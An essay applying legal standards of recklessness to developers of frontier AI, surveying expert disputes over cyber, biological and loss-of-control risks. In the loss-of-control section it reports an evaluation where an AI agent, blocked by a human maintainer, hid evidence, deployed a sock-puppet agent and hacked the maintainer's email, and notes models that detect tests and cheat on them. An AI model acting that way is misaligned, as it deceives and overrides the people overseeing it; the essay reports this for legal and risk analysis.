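# What counts as reckless disregard of risk when experts dispute the dangers of frontier AI

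## What does it mean in law to act recklessly?

Recklessness is a mental state in criminal and civil law. Roughly, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Lawyers place it between knowledge, where someone is practically certain of causing harm, and negligence, where someone fails to take reasonable care, often because they never thought of the danger. Which of these mental states a person had can determine whether their conduct is a crime, how serious the crime is, and whether a defendant who loses a civil case must pay punitive damages as well as compensation.

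Judges developed the legal concept of recklessness in cases about fires, cars, guns and gas pipes. Critics now apply it to the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Experts disagree about how large some of the dangers of those systems are, and about whether others exist at all. Whether someone can recklessly disregard a risk that qualified people say does not exist depends first on what the standard requires, and courts and legislatures have defined it differently.

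### Four states of mind and one bad set of brakes

Mens rea is the mental state that a prosecutor must prove, in addition to the act, to convict someone of a crime. The best-known American scheme comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for legislators adopted in 1962 and later reissued with notes. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so the Code has no legal force of its own. But Herbert Wechsler, its chief drafter, counted thirty-four states whose new criminal codes it had influenced, some heavily and some barely. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, first published in 2003, Simons (2022) credits the drafters with clearing away older categories, such as "malice aforethought", that courts could stretch almost at will.

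The drafters kept four mental states. Suppose that a car with failing brakes hits and kills a pedestrian. In descending order of blame, the driver might have acted with:

1. Purpose. Causing the death is her conscious object. She wants this pedestrian dead and is counting on the brakes to make it look like an accident.
2. Knowledge. She has no wish to hurt anyone, but she is practically certain that she will. The pedal already goes to the floor, the street at the bottom of the hill is a packed market, and she sets off anyway because she is late.
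3. Recklessness. A mechanic has warned her that the brakes could fail any day. She puts off the repair to save money, drives to work and hopes.
4. Negligence. The brakes have been grinding for weeks and she has never given it a thought, though any ordinarily careful driver would have.

If a hidden factory defect caused the crash without any warning, she had none of the four.

A reckless driver and a negligent driver may put a pedestrian in the same danger, but only the reckless driver is aware of it. Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, and where a criminal statute names no mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Recklessness is therefore the default minimum for criminal guilt, and negligence suffices only where a legislature chooses it.

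### The recklessness clause

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person acts recklessly if they "consciously disregard[] a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The Code implies this with the word "consciously", while Oregon's version, which the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025) reproduces, says explicitly that the person "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk. The driver who heard the mechanic's warning in March may not be thinking about it in June, though she could recall it with a moment's thought. Simons asks whether the law should count such latent knowledge as awareness, and finds no clear answer in the Code.

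A person consciously disregards a risk when she knows about it and goes ahead anyway. A driver who hears the warning and takes the bus instead has not disregarded the risk. The case is harder if she drives but keeps to back streets and stays under twenty miles an hour, since she has plainly taken some account of the risk. A jury would have to judge whether that was enough.

The risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable. A risk is substantial if, given the probability and gravity of the harm, it is large enough that running it needs a justification. How large that is when nobody can supply a number is a separate dispute. A risk is unjustifiable if the person's reasons and the expected benefits do not warrant it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the official notes to a state law modelled on the Code, quotes Wechsler's example of a surgeon who performs an operation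 that will very likely kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, because the risk is justified. Likewise, our driver might be blameless if her passenger were bleeding to death and no ambulance could come. Simons points out that the drafters never settled whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are two separate requirements or one sliding scale, on which a small risk becomes substantial when there is no good reason to run it.

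The remaining element is gross deviation. Jurors must weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about, then decide whether the conduct falls far enough below the law-abiding standard to deserve condemnation. The drafters acknowledged that this gives little guidance. In a passage that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, they wrote that there is "no way to state this value judgment that does not beg the ...".

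To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must therefore satisfy both a subjective test and an objective one. The subjective test is whether the defendant was personally aware of the risk, and the objective test is whether the defendant's conduct was a gross deviation from how other people ought to behave.

### England changes its mind twice

English judges debated for half a century whether recklessness requires awareness of the risk. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the coins in it. Gas seeped next door and partly asphyxiated a woman. The appeal court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict him for mere wickedness. The jury should have asked whether he foresaw that this kind of harm might happen and went ahead anyway.

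*Recklessness* (Crosby, 2008) describes that test as attractive because it punishes a free choice to take a risk and gives jurors a fairly simple question. The paper faults the test for acquitting a person who cares so little about others that the danger never crosses his mind.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, tried to close that gap in *Caldwell* (decided in 1981, reported in 1982). A drunk man had set fire to a hotel after a quarrel with its owner, and said it had not occurred to him that he was endangering the guests. Lord Diplock ruled that a person who creates a risk that would be obvious to an ordinary prudent individual is reckless if he either recognises some risk and carries on, or never thinks about it. This was harsh on people who could not have seen the danger however hard they thought. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a fourteen-year-old girl of low intelligence had set a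 shed alight, and the judges felt bound to treat her as reckless.

*Caldwell* also left a gap that matters for disputed risks. Crosby describes how several scholars noticed that neither half of Lord Diplock's test covers a defendant who considers whether there is a risk and wrongly concludes that there is none. He has thought about the risk, and he has not knowingly run one because he recognised none. No defendant ever won on this ground. The man in *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* (1987), who broke a shop window while showing off a martial arts kick, came closest. The magistrates acquitted him, but on appeal the judges held that he had only believed he had reduced the risk as far as possible, and that he was reckless because he knew some risk remained.

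Crosby also reports an objection to *Caldwell* from the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, which has new relevance in an age of specialist technology companies. An expert may see a danger that an ordinary prudent person would miss. Under *Caldwell*'s wording that risk was not "obvious", so an expert who saw it and ignored it might not count as reckless, though he would have under *Cunningham*.

The Lords abandoned *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out on the concrete. It spread and caused about a million pounds of damage. Under the new test, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* quotes, the defendant must have been aware of a risk, and it must have been unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him. The test doesn't require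 a substantial risk or a gross deviation, so on paper English recklessness is broader than the American kind in both respects, though it is no easier to prove where the defendant sincerely saw no danger.

Crosby does not think this settled the matter. She would convict some people who gave no thought to a risk, provided they were capable of seeing it and their reason for not thinking about it was blameworthy.

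### Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code is closer to the American model. Under section 5.4, a person is reckless about a result if "aware of a substantial risk that the result will occur" and if taking the risk is unjustifiable, given the circumstances the person knows. The official guide, the Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, explains that the person must actually be aware of the risk. The obviousness of a risk is evidence of awareness but cannot replace it. The guide gives the example of a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol and causes an explosion. The risk is obvious, but unless the motorist was suicidal, the most likely explanation is that he was not thinking, which makes him negligent at most.

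Whether the risk was substantial is a separate question, which the Attorney-General's Department judges from the standpoint of a reasonable observer at the time, before anyone knew the outcome. A defendant cannot escape liability by showing with hindsight that the harm could never have happened. The department's guide suggests that the drafters chose the word "substantial" for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The Victorian Law Reform Commission records that state laws differ. Victoria requires foresight that harm is probable, while New South Wales, for most offences against the person other than murder, accepts foresight that it is possible.

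### Recklessness in civil cases

Conduct can be legally reckless without being a crime. In tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongs, an injured person can allege recklessness and sue for money. American courts usually begin with the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarises and clarifies judge-made rules.

Under section 500 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a person is reckless if they act "knowing or having reason to know of facts" that would lead a reasonable person to realise that the conduct creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, and that the risk is substantially greater than negligence would involve. Rapp (2008) quotes this definition in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* but disapproves of it. Under the official comments to section 500, a person can be liable either for knowingly running the risk or for knowing the facts and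 failing to grasp what any reasonable person would have concluded from them.

A driver who hears her brakes grinding for weeks but never concludes that they are dangerous may be reckless in tort, even though a criminal court following the Model Penal Code would call her negligent.

Section 2 of the Third Restatement still allows recklessness to be shown in either of two ways. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same position. The precaution the person skipped must also have been so small a burden, relative to the danger, that skipping it shows indifference. This is easy to judge when a driver endangers pedestrians by not replacing worn brake pads, but harder when the precaution would make a company lose a year's lead over its rivals.

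The main advantage for plaintiffs of proving recklessness is that they may win punitive damages, which are money awarded to punish the defendant. Rapp explains that negligence generally cannot support such damages, while recklessness can. Proving recklessness can also defeat contractual waivers and some legal immunities that would block a negligence claim. Most liability insurance covers reckless harm but excludes intended harm, so a defendant who was reckless is often more worth suing than one who intended the harm.

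Rapp finds no consistency among hundreds of decisions on section 500, and suspects that judges often call conduct reckless when turning a particular plaintiff away would feel wrong. His deeper objection is that people who run terrible risks have often convinced themselves that the risk is small, and someone who has underestimated a risk has not consciously disregarded it, at least not at its true size. He would stop trying to define the mental state and instead describe recklessness by its effect, which is to let some victims recover where negligence law would not. That may work for sports injuries, but it seems much less attractive for punishment, because the defendant's choice is supposed to justify the punishment.

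### What the US Supreme Court did in 2023

Two decisions in June 2023 focused on what the defendant believed. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* concerned pharmacy chains that offered discounts to many customers while reporting higher prices to government health programmes as their "usual and customary" ones. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, and its definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The lower court had ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" their way, whatever they had thought at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. If the companies believed their claims were false, or were conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they were, a respectable argument their lawyers constructed afterwards would not protect them.

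The defendant in *Counterman v. Colorado* had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, some of them alarming. The state convicted him by proving that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the constitutional protection of free speech also requires proof that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware others could take his words as threats of violence and sent them anyway.

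*SuperValu* is the more useful of the two cases for thinking about disputed risks. The meaning of the phrase at issue was open to honest disagreement, and the Court held that this does not by itself clear a defendant who believed its claims were false. The same reasoning protects a defendant who sincerely believed they were true. But neither case involved physical danger, *Counterman* rests on free speech, and in *SuperValu* the Court expressly left open whether an objective form of recklessness might sometimes suffice. The Court has shown a fairly strong preference for a subjective test, but has not made it a rule for every statute. Whose estimate of a risk should count is still disputed.

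### Crimes that need a death and crimes that do not

Recklessness is only ever part of an offence. It attaches to something, and what it attaches to makes a great difference.

In homicide law, recklessness applies to a death that the defendant caused. Simons (2014) gives the usual American grading in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*: killing purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is often involuntary manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide. Many states also treat the worst reckless killings as murder, such as when someone kills a person by firing into an occupied house, because they consider such extreme indifference to life as bad as an intention to kill.

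An endangerment offence is a crime committed by creating a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. Our driver could be guilty before she reached the bottom of the hill, even if the brakes held. The Attorney-General's Department describes the risk itself as the incriminating result in similar Australian offences.

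For ordinary dangers, endangerment offenses are convenient because police can act before anyone dies. When experts dispute the danger and nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor has to prove the danger itself, with expert witnesses on both sides. A death in a homicide case at least proves that the harm was possible, even if it can't prove that the risk looked substantial beforehand. But for a large enough catastrophe, a law that applies only after people have died would come too late.

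### A standard that presupposes a risk

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for deriving them. It is worse than not knowing how a die will land, where everyone accepts that each face has one chance in six, and worse than an ordinary shortage of data, where everyone agrees on what data would settle the question. One expert's estimate may be a hundred times another's, and neither can show the other where the mistake is.

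Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains them, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Some of the feared harms are of a familiar kind, such as a criminal using a model to break into computers. Others have no precedent. The main example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' and users' wishes in ways they cannot stop. There is no record of catastrophic loss-of-control accidents from which to calculate how often they happen.

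Suppose that two competent mechanics inspect the driver's car. One expects the brakes to fail within a month, and the other thinks the noise is harmless. She believes the second, whose opinion is also the one she would like to hear, and drives. The case becomes harder if the brakes are of a new kind that no one has ever driven on, the mechanics disagree about how they work, and half the profession thinks the supposed fault is physically impossible.

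Every definition above assumes it is settled whether there is a risk for her to be aware of. The Model Penal Code and *R v G* require that she knew of a risk, but she knows for certain only that some experts assert one. The Australian guide relies on a reasonable observer to determine whether the risk was substantial, and the Restatements rely on a reasonable person to draw the right conclusion from the facts. Here, reasonable people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts.

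## What do experts disagree about when they assess frontier AI risks?

People call a risk "disputed" in several situations, which we can illustrate with mechanics inspecting a car. If one expects the brakes to fail this month and another expects them to last five years, they disagree about likelihood. If both think the car is dangerous, but one blames the brake fluid and the other a worn cable, they disagree about mechanism, and the driver may pay for the wrong repair. If one thinks a noise is a sign of danger and another insists it comes from the radio, they disagree about whether there is any risk at all.

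AI experts have all of these disagreements, but the mix depends on the hazard. They argue mostly about scale when they assess cyberattacks and mostly about mechanism when they assess biological weapons. Researchers have run an experiment to test part of the question of mechanism for biological weapons. Experts disagree on all of these points when they assess loss of control and human extinction, including whether the danger is real.

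### Cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks already happen, so the evidence that they are possible isn't just theoretical. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, includes a comment from the computer security researcher Dawn Song that AI agents can now discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. Fraudsters use AI too: *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) mentions scammers who used deepfakes, or fabricated recordings, of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

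It is unclear how much AI will add to harms such as cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The panel's median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These totals include crimes in which AI played no part, so they don't measure how much of the increase AI caused.

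Experts also disagree somewhat about the mechanism, because a tool that finds holes in software helps both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest the field has to a shared account of the evidence. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report lists the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. Still, forecasters can check their predictions against each year's losses, which they can't expect to do for the other hazards.

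### Biological weapons

According to AI Governance Tracker, several developers released models in 2025 although they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards as a precaution.

Much of the argument is about what stops an amateur today. A model that answers technical questions removes the obstacle if amateurs lack knowledge, but it helps much less if they lack practical skill, equipment and materials.

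Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but could not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to choose the chemicals themselves. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

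Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

That result is only weak support for the less worried experts, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the paper's calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through almost every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

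Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The result also doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist.

Before the trial's results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. They were wrong about both groups and about the gap between them, but for most AI risks there is never a result to check such predictions against.

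### Loss of control

Loss of control lacks both a track record and an agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common definition clear enough to act on, so an expert who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 20% may be imagining different events.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that have become better, in tests, at working on their own and at automating AI research. Some can tell a test from real use, and some have learned to cheat on tests and to obscure their plans to do so. But the report finds "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether and how these abilities would lead to a loss of control. It also notes that detailed threat models are lacking and that it is difficult to say how capable an AI system must be before mandatory precautions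 make sense.

Nine months later, a researcher who had long been among the calmer people in AI safety gave a much more alarming assessment.

### Why Christiano thinks a takeover is likely

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he has long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

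In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he means a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which anyone trying to stop them, even the US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the odds are roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

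AI companies are automating their own research, so AI systems increasingly do the work of building better ones. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as calling this his main worry for the very short term. Each improvement could speed up the next until the process produces superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at almost everything. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of this happening within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

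He then argues that developers would probably lose control of such systems, because training rewards a model for high scores, which is not the same as giving it its developers' goals. In Toronto, he gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email.

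Christiano also doesn't expect companies to find it easy to stop halfway, because their security is weak enough that someone might steal a model they were holding back, and their methods of assessing risk may be too immature to catch trouble in time. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year is more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

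The chance that superintelligence takes over is the chance that someone builds it, multiplied by the chance that its builders then lose control. If development proceeds at full speed, Christiano puts the chance of building it within a year at about one in three, and the chance of a takeover above 10%. Together, these estimates imply that the chance of its builders losing control is above roughly 30%. Someone who rejects his conclusion can dispute either the chance that superintelligence is built or the chance that its builders lose control.

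Others agree with him. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a one in ten chance of human extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warn of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, though whether anyone could hold that warning against their employers is a separate question.

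### Why other researchers think the risk is speculative

Many experts doubt that very powerful AI will arrive soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and if so, expected it around 2050. Christiano gives a one in three chance of something more powerful within a year. The two forecasts seem unlikely to both be well calibrated.

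However, the panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, when much of what alarmed Christiano took place. The panel may also underestimate the pace of AI progress. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

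Other sceptics dispute the second number. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions had to reorganise around them. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since a model that excels at mathematics still can't use a bank account or a weapon unless somebody gives it access. People tend to demand more proof of reliability before giving AI more dangerous jobs, and engineers can limit a system they don't trust by ordinary means such as restricting its permissions, monitoring it and installing an off switch. On this view, a takeover would require many separate people to keep making bad decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor call such risks speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero.

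Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters add that smaller disasters would probably come first and frighten governments into acting.

The sceptics' most quoted argument is that people who put a percentage on extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models", a complaint by Narayanan and Kapoor that Shendruk quotes. A forecast of rain rests on physics and a long record of past weather, and a forecast of extinction by AI has no equivalent of either. This is a strong objection to the figure of 10% but a much weaker one to the worry behind it, because someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has no better model.

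The argument from ordinary engineering is better, since it gives a positive reason to expect the risk to be low. The GitHub incident is a problem for this argument, because the agent responded to a human check by deceiving the person and taking access nobody had given it. A sceptic can fairly reply that this happened in an evaluation, that people found out, and that hacking an email account is a long way from overpowering an army.

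### What the surveys measure

Newspapers often quote a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reproduces the question, which asks for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so it would be odd to call 5% a consensus.

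AI Impacts, which ran the survey, calculates in its *FAQ* that the median would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out had all been the least concerned. This addresses a common suspicion that unworried researchers gave up on the survey, but it can't cover those who ignored the invitation. The median depends heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly modified version of the question beforehand, and their median was around 50%.

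Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also asked experts about more specific harms. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds, and they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The table compares the highest of the five leading estimates with the others.

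| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
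| The same experts, if AI progress is slow | An AI catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | An AI catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

These estimates concern different harms and deadlines, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears once those are stated alongside them. An expert could, without contradiction, give 62% for an accident that kills fifty people and 2% for one that kills a tenth of humanity. The thresholds can also be strange. Saeri and colleagues count both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and they acknowledge that different experts may have had different harms in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a one in four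 chance that, if AI progress is rapid, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will reach $93 billion or more in 2031. Losses that large would be terrible, but very different from a million deaths.

Some of the disagreement persists after discussion. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated on existential risks in four stages. Kauk puts the remaining gap between the two groups at roughly a factor of ten. Relying on the best expert alone would not help much either, because individual experts are themselves uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

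Policy preferences are even harder to convert into probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could reasonably hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, with far less spread than the humans' answers. But the models probably learned from the same published surveys and arguments, so their answers are closer to a repetition of those sources than to 241 independent opinions.

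Surveys like these can measure what a group of experts believes, how much its members disagree and whether they are changing their minds, but not whether their beliefs are accurate. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

### Which disputes could testing settle?

More testing could settle much of the argument about biological weapons. A larger trial with newer models would narrow the range around the 1.4 estimate, and a trial with trained biologists would show whether they gain more than novices do. Neither trial would measure how many people want to build such a weapon, which also affects the risk. For cyberattacks, investigators can study real incidents to learn how much AI contributed, and researchers can test whether a given model helps attackers more than defenders.

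Testing can also settle some disputes about how an AI takeover would happen. Researchers can measure how much AI research a model does without help and how often it deceives the people checking its work. If the automation of research stalls, Christiano's estimate of one in three will look much too high. The panel's estimate of 2050 will look much too late if automation keeps accelerating.

It is much harder to test how a system far more capable than any existing one would behave. When models can recognise a test, we would expect good results both from a safe model and from one that behaves well only while someone is watching. A bad result is more informative, but developers may fix that particular fault, and experts can still disagree about the next model.

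Waiting does little to settle the disagreement either. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's 10% estimate of an AI takeover in the coming year and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a takeover, they should still think Christiano's estimate has about a 47% chance of being right, because it implied a 90% chance of no takeover. A takeover would settle the question, but courts might then no longer exist to decide whether anyone had been reckless.

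## Whose estimate of a risk decides whether someone was reckless?

An English lodger named Parker set fire to the sofa of the tenant he lived with while she was out. She was unhappy in her council house, and he hoped the fire would make it uninhabitable so that the council would have to move her. Nobody was home in the house next door, which shared a wall with hers, but Parker had not checked. Prosecutors charged him with damaging property while being reckless about endangering life. He argued that he could not have endangered people who weren't there.

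This was a bad legal argument, because the offence does not require that anyone was in danger. But it raises the question of what a risk is. *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* (Stark, 2019) embellishes the case by supposing that Parker thought the neighbours might be home. If there was a 10% chance that they were, and a 50% chance that the fire would then kill them, Parker ran a 5% risk of killing them. A friend who had just seen them at work would have put the risk at zero.

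If we set quantum physics aside, as theorists usually do, someone with complete information would give every harm a probability of one or zero, because they would know whether it was going to happen. A risk therefore exists only from the viewpoint of someone who lacks some of the facts. Before a court can say how large a risk was, it has to decide which facts to count and whose estimate to use.

Parker and the friend disagree because only one of them knows where the neighbours are. Experts on frontier AI often disagree even after reading the same test results. Legal theorists worked out most of their answers with cases like Parker's in mind, and those answers work less well when people draw different conclusions from the same facts.

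### The defendant's own estimate

On the belief-centred view, the risk a defendant ran is the risk she believed she was running. Its best-known defenders are the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, who set it out in a 2009 book with Stephen Morse. They would reduce all of criminal law to one rule, which forbids people to take risks that their reasons don't justify, given how large they believe those risks to be.

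*Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons's review of Alexander and Ferzan's book, quotes their main example. A man drops a bowling ball from a tall building to measure gravity for himself, believing he is putting people below in extreme danger. His companion thinks the danger is even greater. The doorman would put it slightly lower, and a window washer with a better view can see that hardly anyone is below. Alexander and Ferzan think it would be arbitrary to make the man's guilt depend on which of these people a court consults, so they judge him by his own estimate.

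One element remains objective. The court uses the man's own beliefs to settle how large the risk was and what he hoped to gain, but it decides for itself whether the gain was worth the risk. He can't avoid a finding of recklessness by saying he values physics very highly.

Suppose two developers, Hilda and Gordon, each run a company and make its decisions alone. They have trained identical models and have the same test results and expert opinions. Hilda thinks there is a 20% chance that releasing the model will cause a catastrophe, while Gordon sincerely thinks there is no chance. Both release it, and so far nothing has gone wrong. Assume that nothing either of them hopes to achieve would justify a 20% chance of catastrophe.

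On the belief-centred view, Hilda is reckless and Gordon is not. This is true even if Gordon's model later causes deaths and Hilda's never does, because Alexander and Ferzan hold that outcomes do not affect blame.

There is a serious argument for treating Hilda more harshly. Greenberg, in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, argues that people can respond to a reason only if they are aware of it. If I am hammering and don't realise that I might smash through your wall, I may stop because I am tired, but not to protect your wall. Someone who knows about the risk therefore has an extra opportunity to avoid it. Hilda did not take that opportunity, and her willingness to gamble with other people's lives at a one-in-five risk is hard to excuse.

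The belief test has perverse effects as a rule for an industry, though. In a review of *Crime and Culpability* by Alexander, Ferzan and Morse, Lawford-Smith points out that defendants would have an incentive to convince themselves that their risks were low. A motorist has limited room to do this, because everyone knows roughly how dangerous it is to drive through a red light. But a developer has no accident record to check her belief against, and she can always find a qualified person who thinks she has nothing to worry about.

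Arguing that a 20% risk was worth running won't help Hilda in court, because the court will judge that for itself. But if she convinces herself that the risk is zero, she has a complete defence. If she closes her company instead, Gordon is still in business, and he has less reason to pay for safeguards because he sees no danger. A test based purely on the developer's own belief therefore deters only developers who take the danger seriously.

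### Separating the risk from the person

The belief test also covers people who endangered nobody. Lawford-Smith gives the example of someone who sticks pins into a voodoo doll, expecting to hurt an enemy. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, gives a more realistic one. A law professor who is a single parent plans to take his children with him to a conference in Tel Aviv. Television reports show what is essentially a war zone, but he is anxious to attend and takes them anyway. On arrival he learns that all the violence is in Ramallah and that his children were never in danger.

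Robinson assumes that most people would not convict the professor of reckless endangerment. He thinks the professor would be guilty under the Model Penal Code, because its test is only whether the professor disregarded a risk as it appeared to him.

Robinson traces the trouble to the Code's drafters, who combined two questions. The first is which risks the law prohibits. People need to know this in advance, and the answer should be simple and the same for everyone. The second is whether a particular person deserves condemnation. A court decides this after the event, and the answer properly depends on what that person understood and was capable of. When a court says only whether a defendant was reckless, nobody else can tell which question it answered. An acquittal may mean that the conduct is allowed or that this defendant had an excuse.

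The separation helps a good deal with Hilda and Gordon. If a court acquits Gordon because he was sincere, other developers still don't know whether they may release a model like his. Robinson would have the court ask first whether the release created a prohibited risk, and only then examine what each developer was thinking. The answer to the first question has to be the same for both, because they did the same thing on the same evidence. If the risk was not prohibited, Hilda, like the professor, would be guilty of an attempt at most.

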